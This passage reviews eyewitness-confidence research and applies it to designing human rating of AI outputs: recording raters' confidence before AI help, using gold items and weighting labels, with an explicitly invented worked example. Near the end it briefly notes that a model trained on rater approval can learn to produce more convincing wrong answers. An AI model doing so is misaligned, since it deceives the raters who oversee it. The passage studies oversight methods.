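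*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes better evidence from a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe. People played either witnesses or lineup administrators, and the administrators were told to follow a script. Some administrators believed that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never in the lineup. Witnesses who chose that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. Every administrator denied giving feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. A script and good intentions therefore don't reliably prevent administrators from influencing a witness's confidence.

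Police can easily keep the lineup administrator from knowing when the witness is looking at the suspect. Another detective, a dispatcher or an office worker who doesn't know who the suspect is can read out the instructions. A small department can instead put the photos in folders and shuffle them, so that the officer can't tell which photo the witness is looking at.

This precaution works only until the witness talks to someone else, so the witness has to state their confidence immediately. Later corrections may not help much. In the 1994 experiment by Luus and Wells, witnesses who heard nothing about their partner's choice averaged 6.9 on a ten-point confidence scale. Those told that their partner had picked the same person averaged 8.8, and those also told that the partner had since withdrawn the identification still averaged 8.5.

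Ronald Cotton's case shows why it matters to record an eyewitness's initial confidence. Jennifer Thompson, who had survived a rape, hesitated over a set of photos for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and she confidently identified Cotton at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photos. Without a record of her first words, a jury would have to rely on her memory, which no longer included her early doubts.

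A reasonable objection to the rule is that what a witness learns later can justify more confidence. If a hesitant witness learns that the suspect has a record of similar crimes, the suspect is more likely to be guilty, so the witness has some reason to feel surer, much as a rater does when an accurate assistant agrees. Wells and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is the jury's job to weigh the criminal record. The record can still influence the jury through the witness's confidence if the judge excludes it from the trial, and the jury may count it twice if the judge admits it.

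American police were slow to change. The Justice Department's first national guide on eyewitness evidence, in 1999, included the confidence statement. But in 2001 no US jurisdiction used administrators who didn't know which person was the suspect, and in a 2013 survey of 1,377 police agencies that Smalarz cites, only 31% did. By 2017 eight states required such administrators by law. The Justice Department's revised procedures of that year include both precautions. So do the 2020 scientific recommendations that Berkowitz and colleagues cite as best practice, which also include recording the whole procedure on video.

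### How much does early confidence reveal?

Recording an eyewitness's early confidence is useful only if that confidence is related to accuracy, which many American courts have doubted. New Jersey courts instruct jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". These doubts came largely from studies in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy was usually modest.

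Wixted and Wells argue that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is the wrong measure, because it can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, depending on how many witnesses choose each level of confidence. In the original data from three of the older experiments, the average correlation was 0.37, which accounts for only 14% of the variation. Yet witnesses who picked the suspect were right 97.0% of the time at the highest level of confidence and 61.4% at the lowest.

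Their main claim covers adults at what they call pristine lineups, which meet five conditions:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out.
3. The witness hears that the culprit may be absent.
4. Neither the administrator nor the witness knows who the suspect is.
5. The witness states their confidence at the time of the identification.

Across 15 experiments designed to meet these conditions, witnesses who picked the suspect with 90% to 100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time overall, and at least 94% of the time in every experiment. Those with 0% to 20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected from random picks in a typical experiment, where half of the lineups contained the culprit.

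The 97.1% figure leaves out everyone who picked a filler, so it doesn't mean that very confident witnesses almost never make mistakes. Most of these experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells divided the wrong picks from lineups without the culprit by the number of people in the lineup. For a six-person lineup, this removes five out of six of those mistakes from the calculation.

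This makes a large difference. In an experiment that Brewer and Wells published in 2006, witnesses with 90% to 100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time when wrong picks of any kind counted as errors. If the lineups had six people, the accuracy for suspects alone would be

$$\frac{0.849}{0.849+0.151/6}\approx 97\%.$$

Courts need the higher accuracy figure, which leaves out witnesses who picked a filler, because fillers are known to be innocent and are not prosecuted. But that figure reflects the design of the lineup as well as how well witnesses can judge their own accuracy. Raters' tasks have no fillers, so none of their mistakes can be left out in this way.

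The 97% figure also depends on how often the police have the right person. Suppose that only a quarter of lineups contained the culprit, and that witnesses otherwise behaved as they did in the experiments. The accuracy of highly confident picks would fall from 97% to about 92%, so about one in twelve would be of an innocent person, and that of the least confident picks would fall from 64% to about 37%. Highly confident witnesses would still be right more often than the least confident ones, but a court that relied on the 97% figure would convict more innocent people than it expected.

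### The case against relying on it

Wixted and Wells write that low confidence at the first identification should outweigh everything else a jury might consider about the witness's reliability, including good lighting and a long look at the culprit. In a 2019 criminal trial, Wixted testified that confidence on the first memory test was the most important factor. Berkowitz and colleagues object to this "confidence trumps all" message, mainly as it applies to highly confident witnesses.

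One of their objections is that something may contaminate a witness before the lineup. They imagine that a customer punches a shop clerk. In hospital, the clerk sees a newspaper photo of a man arrested for a similar attack, decides he is the culprit, and later picks him out of a police lineup with high confidence. The officer running the lineup could follow every rule and still record confidence that came partly from the newspaper.

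This may be a common problem. Berkowitz and colleagues looked at 703 exonerations in which mistaken eyewitness evidence had contributed to the conviction. In 321 of them (46%), the innocent person had first become a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory. Sometimes the witness had given a description that fitted them, and sometimes the witness had spotted them in public, as the victim did with McKinley Cromedy. A witness who has spotted someone in public may recognise them at the formal lineup from that sighting rather than from the crime.

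Wixted and Wells could reply that their claim applies only to the first, uncontaminated test of memory, which in these cases took place before the lineup. These cases would then not contradict the claim, but it would be harder to use, because the police often can't know what a witness has already seen.

Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that confidence is a better guide to accuracy for some witnesses than for others. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in mistaken identifications, and confidence is a weaker guide among people aged 40 and over. In one set of experiments, people who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. If that figure counts picks of fillers as errors, it isn't directly comparable with the 97%. The same conversion for a six-person lineup would raise it to about 90%, but the error rate would still be more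 than three times as high. The speed of the choice matters too, and speed, confidence and skill at recognising faces together predicted accuracy better than confidence alone.

Nobody knows how often highly confident first identifications are wrong in real cases. No database records how many arrests or trials depend on eyewitnesses, let alone each witness's initial confidence. Even with fair lineups, some experiments find lower accuracy. In one from 2016, highly confident picks were right only about 86% of the time, and Wixted and Wells say there is no obvious reason for the lower figure.

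These objections weaken the case for treating a confident identification as close to proof, but they hardly affect the case for recording confidence. Both sides accept that a witness's early doubt is a warning that the identification may be wrong, and that confidence in the courtroom is unreliable.

### When the police break the rules

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, worry about the opposite mistake. Courts might read "confidence is informative if the lineup is pristine" as "only if", and tell jurors to ignore the witness's confidence whenever the police broke a rule. Jurors would then lose useful evidence over a violation that may have made little difference.

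In an experiment by Mickes and others, witnesses who identified the suspect were right 93% of the time, whether or not they had heard the culprit might be absent. Lineup rules also change. In 2011, researchers might have insisted on showing photos one at a time, but the Justice Department suggested in its 2017 guidelines that this may produce less accurate evidence than showing them together.

Unfair lineups are a more serious problem because they make confident picks less accurate. In one experiment, the culprit had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. Highly confident picks were right about 66% of the time when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, compared with 86% when everyone had it or it was hidden. In another experiment, picks made with the top confidence rating were 100% accurate in fair lineups and 80% accurate in lineups biased against the suspect.

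Mickes and colleagues interpret such results as showing that the maximum accuracy is lower, while confidence still separates stronger identifications from weaker ones just as well. This interpretation fits some of the experiments better than others. In one, the "innocent suspect" was a photo of the culprit with slightly altered hair, skin, nose and face shape. Highly confident picks were right only about 70% of the time, and Wixted and Wells describe the link between confidence and accuracy as clearly weaker than in fair lineups. They do not report, for any of these experiments, that confident witnesses were right less often than hesitant ones in the same condition.

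The results for administrators who know the suspect seem to conflict. In the 2001 experiment with scripted administrators, the administrators' expectations made mistaken witnesses more confident. But Mickes and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which administrators steered witnesses towards the suspect. Steered witnesses who picked an innocent suspect were less confident than unsteered witnesses who did the same, while those who picked the guilty suspect were equally confident with or without steering, so steering made confidence a better guide to whether a witness had picked the guilty person.

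Timing may explain the difference. Pressure before the choice can push doubtful witnesses into picking someone, but they may still feel their doubts when asked how confident they are. A smile or a nod after the choice gives them a reason to stop doubting. If so, a prompt confidence statement can still reveal some of the harm from steering, unless the administrator has already reacted to the choice. Mickes and colleagues set the rule about prompt statements apart from the other four because it concerns the confidence judgment, not the identification.

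### Does an early statement protect the witness?

If feedback inflates confidence because witnesses have no stored record of how sure they were, then having them judge their confidence beforehand should help them resist it. In Wells and Bradfield's *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections* (1999), thinking privately about how sure they were did help witnesses on at least some questions when they did it before the feedback, but made no difference when they did it afterward.

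In the experiment, privately thinking about their confidence also made witnesses somewhat more confident, even without feedback. Promptly asking witnesses how confident they are is therefore safer than having them reflect on it at length, which may inflate their confidence.

Quinlivan, Neuschatz and colleagues (2009), in *Do prophylactics prevent inflation?*, asked participants directly how certain they were, which is closer to what police would ask. Participants tried to identify an offender's voice from recordings that didn't include it, so every choice was wrong. Among those who stated their certainty before hearing confirming feedback, people who answered further questions immediately did not show the usual inflation, but people who answered a week later did.

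A likely reason is that people forget how unsure they felt sooner than they forget being told they were right. A week of protection is of little use when a trial may be months or years away. The witnesses in *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability* had also stated their confidence before any feedback, but this didn't protect their memory of it. A court therefore needs the original statement, because the witness can't be relied on to remember it.

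### Does the record help people who judge the witness?

Jurors also need to receive the record in a form they can use. Two experiments cited by Smalarz suggest that people judge a witness less favourably after learning that the witness's confidence has grown. But in one of them, people were more forgiving if the witness had a plausible explanation, such as having been nervous at the lineup and remembering more since.

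Explaining a rise in confidence doesn't always restore a witness's credibility. Paiva, Berman and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Confidence Inflation and Explanations for Changes in Confidence*, showed 126 students one of five versions of a filmed interview between an officer and a witness. Students thought the identification less likely to be accurate when the witness explained a rise in her confidence as a sudden realisation than when she had been highly confident from the start. They also thought it less likely to be accurate when the explanation was that something had contaminated her memory.

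Feedback inflates the confidence of both accurate and mistaken witnesses, so a juror who distrusts every witness whose confidence has grown will disbelieve some who were right. To test whether an early record of confidence helps people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, researchers need real identifications whose accuracy they know.

Smalarz ran such a test in 2015 with her 240 witnesses to the airport bag switch. She wanted a fuller record than a written confidence rating, because "pretty certain" can sound firm or doubtful depending on tone of voice. So before giving any feedback, she filmed half of the witnesses answering questions aloud about their confidence and other matters that feedback distorts. She didn't tell them about the camera, and a different interviewer asked slightly different questions when they testified, to discourage them from repeating their earlier answers.

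The early statements contained useful information. The experimenters who heard them without knowing which witnesses were right gave higher ratings to the answers of accurate witnesses than to those of mistaken ones.

The 162 evaluators, divided into three groups, then watched testimony. The first group saw witnesses who had made no early statement. The second and third groups saw witnesses who had made one, but only the third also watched the recording of it. The third group first read that statements taken immediately might be more reliable, since later events could have bolstered the testimony.

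| What evaluators watched | Believed witnesses without feedback | Believed witnesses with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony only; no early statement existed | 60.8% | 54.5% |
| Testimony only; early statement not shown | 44.6% | 64.5% |
| Testimony, then early statement | 43.5% | 56.4% |

Seeing the early statements did not make evaluators better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Feedback raised evaluators' belief in the witnesses by 20 points when they didn't see the statements and by 13 points when they did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

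The test couldn't show whether making a statement had protected the witnesses, because feedback didn't have the expected effect on the comparison group in the first row, which left no harm for an early statement to prevent. Smalarz still thinks some protection is possible, because earlier research suggested that feedback would make accurate and mistaken witnesses harder to tell apart. That didn't happen among witnesses who had made statements, but it didn't happen among the others either.

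One result hints that the early questions did harm. On a ten-point credibility scale, evaluators rated accurate witnesses 1.27 points above mistaken ones when no early statement existed, but only 0.58 and 0.52 points above them in the other two groups. Smalarz suggests that evaluators did better in the first group because feedback, for some reason, had not contaminated those witnesses. If so, the first group's advantage should have come mainly from witnesses who received feedback, but the data show no clear sign of this. Alternatively, the early questions may have made witnesses more guarded when they testified, and so harder to judge.

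These results are weaker evidence against early records than they may seem, because evaluators watched the full testimony before the early statement and may already have made up their minds. Wixted and Wells recommend that jurors use *only* the initial statement when they judge a witness by how confident the witness is. Smalarz did not test this, since no group of evaluators saw the early statement without the later testimony.

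## Recording a rater's confidence before AI help

A developer could easily copy the lineup rule by asking raters for an answer and a confidence rating before the assistant shows them anything. Deciding what to do with the early rating is harder, because AI help can change a rater's answer and may give good reasons for changing it.

### How raters differ from eyewitnesses

A court can use the confidence a witness expressed at the lineup in place of the confidence expressed at trial, because feedback can't change the witness's pick and both are about the same choice. A rater may switch answers after getting AI help, so the earlier confidence may be about a different answer. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that answer A is better, then reads a source that the assistant found and switches to B with 90% confidence. If the developer attached the earlier 70% to the final label, it would count as confidence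 in B, which the rater had given only a 30% chance. Using 30% would be no better, because that figure doesn't take the source into account.

Feedback also adds nothing to a witness's memory of the culprit, whereas AI help may give the rater real evidence, such as a page from a drug manual that settles whether two medicines are safe together. If the rater's confidence rises after the help, the two ratings can't show how much of the rise comes from what the rater learned and how much is inflation.

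When witnesses report how certain they were in the past, a record from the time can show that their memory is wrong. Raters report how sure they are now, so a rater who says 70% before AI help and 90% afterwards hasn't misremembered anything. To find out whether 90% is too high, the developer has to check how often labels given that confidence after help are correct.

Courts can't run that check on a witness, because a witness typically identifies one person once. Researchers know how feedback affects witnesses on average, but nobody can measure how much it affected a particular witness. A rater may label thousands of items, so a developer can mix in gold items to measure how reliable the later ratings are. The developer therefore has less reason than a jury to ignore them.

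The large number of tasks has a drawback, though. By the time raters record their confidence "before help" on item 200, they have already had help on 199 items, and that earlier help may affect the rating. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 24 physicians gave an assessment and a confidence rating before each AI recommendation, while the AI became less reliable from block to block. Their confidence before help fell over the experiment, although their unaided performance did not. Fatigue could explain this, or the AI's errors may have made them doubt themselves.

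The confidence a rater reports before AI help describes their unaided answer. It may also help predict whether the final answer is right, but the developer has to measure that relationship on gold items rather than copy the early figure onto the final label.

### What answering first does to the final answer

Asking raters for an answer before they see the AI's gives a measurement and can also change their final answer. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts people who would otherwise accept the AI's answer without much thought.

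In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers at a Chinese university to answer either before seeing AI advice or only afterwards, and let both groups revise their answers. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choice. Half of the advice each person saw was misleading. For example, one scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

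| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 72 | 76 |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Answering first clearly helped when the advice was misleading. People who answered first performed about as well as a third group that worked without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse than that group.

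On the misleading items, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice were overconfident by 17 points, compared with 32 for those who saw the advice first, because they got more answers right. Average confidence was similar in the two groups and works out at about 70% and 69%. In both groups, people were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, even though the AI was wrong every time. Those who answered first averaged 76.7% confidence when right and 63.3% when wrong, and those who saw the advice first averaged 76.7% and 64.8%.

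Whether answering first raises accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. On Yan's figures, it raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice is bad and lowers it by 1.0 when the advice is good, so it helps overall if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the data are also compatible with a loss of about 12 points when the advice is good, in which case the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time. The groups also differed in more than order, since only one formed its own answer before seeing the advice, and only the other was prompted to reread the scenario.

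In another experiment, where the AI was always right, people did better when they answered before consulting it. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers, the Monty Hall problem and one about the price of a bat and a ball. People without AI averaged 33% correct, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start averaged 49%. Those who had to answer first averaged 38% before they could consult ChatGPT and 67% after.

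The likely reason is that people who had tried first used about twice as many of the ready-made ChatGPT prompts, an average of 1.33 compared with 0.63. Every reply was correct, so using more prompts led to more right answers. If the replies had been wrong, using more of them might have made the results worse. Answering first seems to have made these participants more interested in the AI, whereas it seems to have made Yan's participants, who were shown the AI's advice whether or not they wanted it, more resistant. A developer therefore can't assume that answering first will always reduce reliance.

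People who judge a case before seeing AI help also go without that help when it is good. In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged whether three defendants were guilty. The supposed AI was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Those who gave their judgment before seeing the AI's did better on the third case, but only 35.1% of them got both of the first two right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first. The lower figure reflects judgments made without advice, so it doesn't show that people would have rejected good advice once they saw it.

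Among doctors, the order made little difference overall. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who worked alone first scored 82%, up from 75% before help. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the clinicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher, which was statistically significant. This AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so clinicians who held on to their own first ideas risked scoring lower.

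Forcing a first judgment can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with AI recommendations. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from those recommendations, and the steps were least effective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Revealing the AI's help in stages

If help arrives in stages, with a new confidence rating after each, researchers can see which part of the help inflates confidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 master's students who solved puzzles by choosing the panel that completes a visual pattern. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They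 could revise their answer and confidence each time, and they earned money for correct answers. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points without changing confidence, and the explanation then raised confidence but not accuracy. Recording only the first and last ratings would have shown higher accuracy and slightly higher confidence, and would have hidden the inflation in the last step. In the news-labelling experiment by Wang and colleagues, confidence also rose without any gain in accuracy when a label and an explanation appeared together.

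This is evidence of confidence inflation, but not of a reversal. The one-point fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and Cohen and colleagues don't report whether confident answers were right more often than unsure ones at each stage.

Confidence may have stayed flat at the second stage partly because of the study's design. Each of the two blocks of puzzles ended once a student's first answer had conflicted with the AI's four times. As a result, at least 48% of completed puzzles involved a conflict, which gives people a reason to feel less sure. In ordinary rating work, where an assistant may agree with the rater on most items, its answer alone could raise average confidence.

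Students who were surer of their first answer were less likely to give it up when the AI disagreed. At the lowest confidence level, 81.8% adopted the AI's answer, compared with 35.9% at the highest. This pattern is sensible if the surer students were right more often. However, the AI was right in only about half of these conflicts, and Cohen and colleagues warn that resisting its advice can help or hurt, depending on whether the AI is right.

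Explanations were much more useful on a verbal task. In a separate experiment by the same team, 80 students answered ten LSAT logic questions with help from an AI that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanation got 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, students who saw explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't. This may be because a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes. So a developer who hides explanations because they inflated confidence in the puzzle study could make raters much less accurate on other tasks.

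### A staged procedure for raters

The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tried several of its steps separately, but in the experiments described here, no one tested them all together or trained a model on the resulting weights.

1. The rater answers without AI help and states a confidence, or marks "can't tell". The interface locks this response.
2. The assistant shows evidence, such as sources and quotes, without a verdict.
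3. If the developer wants raters to see the AI's verdict and reasoning, these come next.
4. The rater gives a final answer and a new confidence, and can again choose "can't tell".
5. Gold items go through the same steps, unannounced, and the AI is wrong on some of them.
6. From the gold items, the developer estimates how often final answers are right for each combination of earlier confidence, later confidence and whether the answer changed. These estimates set the weights of the ordinary labels.

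The "can't tell" option belongs in the first step because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with AI advice seldom admit they don't know. A "can't tell" recorded before AI help shows that the rater began with no view.

The assistant should not see the rater's first answer. Everett and colleagues had clinicians paste their initial answers into the system along with the case, and told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinicians' initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. If an assistant has seen a rater's answer and agrees with it, it may be doing little more than repeating that answer, so the agreement should hardly increase the rater's confidence.

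Raters see the evidence before the AI's verdict because people who have already read the evidence are harder to sway. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinion when they saw the summary. Jain and colleagues found that raters in a fact-checking task avoided over-relying on the AI when they saw search results and quotes without a verdict. Showing the evidence first will also weaken the influence of correct verdicts, so the third step is worth testing with and without the verdict.

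If raters can skip the assistant, the interface should record when they do. In the first event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people could choose whether to get advice, and those who asked for it tended to have been less confident in themselves beforehand. If raters do the same, labels made with and without help would differ for reasons other than the help itself.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) already includes an analysis close to the sixth step. It uses ChatBench, a public dataset in which some people answered questions alone and then with an AI. The paper pairs each final answer with the same person's unaided answer and confidence, and estimates how often unaided answers were right at each of three confidence levels. The proposal would also estimate the accuracy of the final answers.

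### A worked example

Suppose raters have completed 1,000 gold items, each a choice between two answers, and the AI is wrong as often on these items as in ordinary work. "Sure" means a confidence of at least 80%. The invented counts below show how many final answers were correct. They exclude items that ended as "can't tell", which went to an expert.

| First response | Sure after help | Unsure after help |
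|---|---|---|
| Sure, then kept the answer | 288 of 320 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Sure, then changed it | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Unsure, then kept the answer | 112 of 160 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Unsure, then changed it | 78 of 120 (65%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| "Can't tell" | 44 of 80 (55%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| All | 554 of 720 (77%) | 163 of 280 (58%) |

A developer who recorded only the later confidence would see 720 "sure" labels with an accuracy of 77%. Recording the first responses too would let the developer split these labels into groups, whose accuracy ranges from 90% down to 55%. The least accurate group, the 80 labels from raters who went from "can't tell" to "sure", is only slightly better than chance.

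The second row shows why the developer can't just copy the earlier confidence onto the final label. These raters were sure of their first answer but then changed it. Their early confidence was no evidence for the new answer, yet when they were also sure after help, the new answer was right 80% of the time.

To set the weights, the developer applies the formula from Afzali and colleagues, $2(p-0.5)$, to the measured accuracy $p$ of each cell. Labels that raters were sure of throughout and kept get a weight of 0.8, and labels that went from "can't tell" to "sure" get 0.1. If ordinary labels follow the same pattern as the gold items, the results are:

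| What the weights depend on | Accuracy after weighting |
|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 71.7% |
| Later confidence | 75.0% |
| Earlier confidence | 78.9% |
| Both, and whether the answer changed | 80.9% |

Confidence recorded before AI help is the better guide here only because of the invented numbers. If the assistant supplied strong evidence, confidence recorded afterward could easily be the better guide.

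The method doesn't assume that surer labels are more accurate. If the "sure" labels in some row were right less often than the "unsure" ones, the counts would show this and the formula would give the "sure" labels less weight. If a cell's accuracy fell below 50%, the formula would give its labels a negative weight. The developer should then set the weight to zero and find out what is misleading the raters.

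Small cells need caution. With 12 correct answers out of 20, the estimate of 60% will typically be off by about 11 points. One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of its column:

$$\hat p=\frac{c+k\,\bar p}{n+k}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers among the cell's $n$ items, $\bar p$ is the column's average accuracy, and $k$ sets how strongly that average counts. Suppose a cell in the "unsure" column held only five items, all answered correctly. The raw estimate would be 100%, which gives the maximum weight of 1. With $k=20$ and a column average of 58%, the estimate is about 66% and the weight about 0.33. Most developers would also have to pool raters who use the same assistant, since few raters will complete 1,000 gold items.

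A developer may have good reason to add extra gold items on which the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 1,000 representative items contain only about 50 AI errors, too few to spread over ten cells. But if AI errors are more common among the gold items than in ordinary work, the results need a further correction, because otherwise raters who follow the AI look worse than they are.

Say the AI is wrong on 40% of the gold items but on only 10% of ordinary ones. Each gold item with an AI error should then count as $0.1/0.4=0.25$ of an item, and each of the others as $0.9/0.6=1.5$. Now take the 80 labels that went from "can't tell" to "sure", and suppose the raters simply copied the AI, which was right on 44 of them and wrong on 36. The corrected accuracy is

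$$\frac{44\times 1.5}{44\times 1.5+36\times 0.25}=88\%,$$

far above the uncorrected 55%. The developer would otherwise have thrown away mostly good labels. To make this correction, the developer needs to know how often the AI is wrong in ordinary work, which random audits can help to estimate.

The estimates will also go out of date. A model trained on raters' approval can learn to write more convincing wrong answers, so a table made at the start of training may overstate how well raters do later.

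### Time, friction and attachment to a first answer

Answering twice takes longer. Everett and colleagues recorded an average of 631 seconds per case when clinicians saw the AI first and 688 when they worked alone first. That difference could be due to chance, but after the researchers excluded six clinicians who hadn't followed the second procedure, the average for that procedure rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant. If each item takes 15% longer, a fixed budget buys about 13% fewer labels. The better weights would have to make up for that loss, so a developer who finds on gold items that earlier confidence adds little should drop the answer before AI help.

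Raters may also dislike recording their confidence before getting AI help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, stricter forcing steps improved decisions, but people found the systems less usable. Too much friction can add mental load and worsen performance. In the brain-teaser experiment, Hussein Keke and colleagues let participants skip the first attempt. Participants did so only once, but they had just two puzzles. Someone on their three-hundredth item might enter "can't tell" every time to get to the AI's answer faster. Including easy gold items, which raters normally get right alone, would reveal this.

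On hard tasks, the first answers may contain very little information. Recchia and colleagues asked people for a best guess on law, medicine and Lojban questions before they chatted with the AI. These guesses were right 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even when people said they were doing more than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, which would give those answers a weight of 0.2. After the chat they were right 71% of the time, so the AI supplied much of what they knew by then.

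Early ratings still have one use on such tasks. They show when a rater had no independent opinion. If a rater can't tell which answer is better and then agrees with the AI, the label mostly reflects the AI's verdict.

Committing to an answer can make people defend it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) lists a firm prior commitment among four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias, along with ambiguous evidence, a credible source and a motive to reach a particular conclusion. But people who answer first can still change their answers when they see advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had made their own estimates moved them about halfway towards the AI's on average, whether that made the estimates better or worse. In Yan's answer-first group, good advice turned a wrong answer into a right one on 19.5% of items, and misleading advice turned a right answer into a wrong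 one on 10.3%.

Raters might be less attached to their first answer if it is hidden during the final step. Some studies show it to them instead. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone, then rated them again four weeks later when they could see the AI output and their own earlier ratings. The study therefore treats the changes as revisions anchored to the first rating rather than as fresh readings made with AI. For rating work, the interface can store the first answer and compare it with the final one without showing it again. Raters will usually remember what they entered a minute ago, so the benefit may be small.

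### Gold items and tasks beyond human ability

Even well-chosen gold items may be a poor guide to the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for, because raters may be worse at spotting the AI's mistakes on those tasks. Suppose that on gold items, raters who keep their answer and are sure of it both before and after AI help are right 90% of the time. Raters who show the same pattern on a harder question could be right far less often, and no one could tell from the ratings.

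A developer can at least look for signs of this by splitting the gold items by difficulty. If accuracy in that cell is 95% on easy items, 90% on moderate ones and 80% on hard ones, then 90% is too high an estimate for even harder items. Questions that took specialists days to settle could serve as the hardest gold items for raters who have 20 minutes. These come closer to the real problem, but people did eventually answer them, and the AI may make different mistakes on questions where nobody can check its answers.
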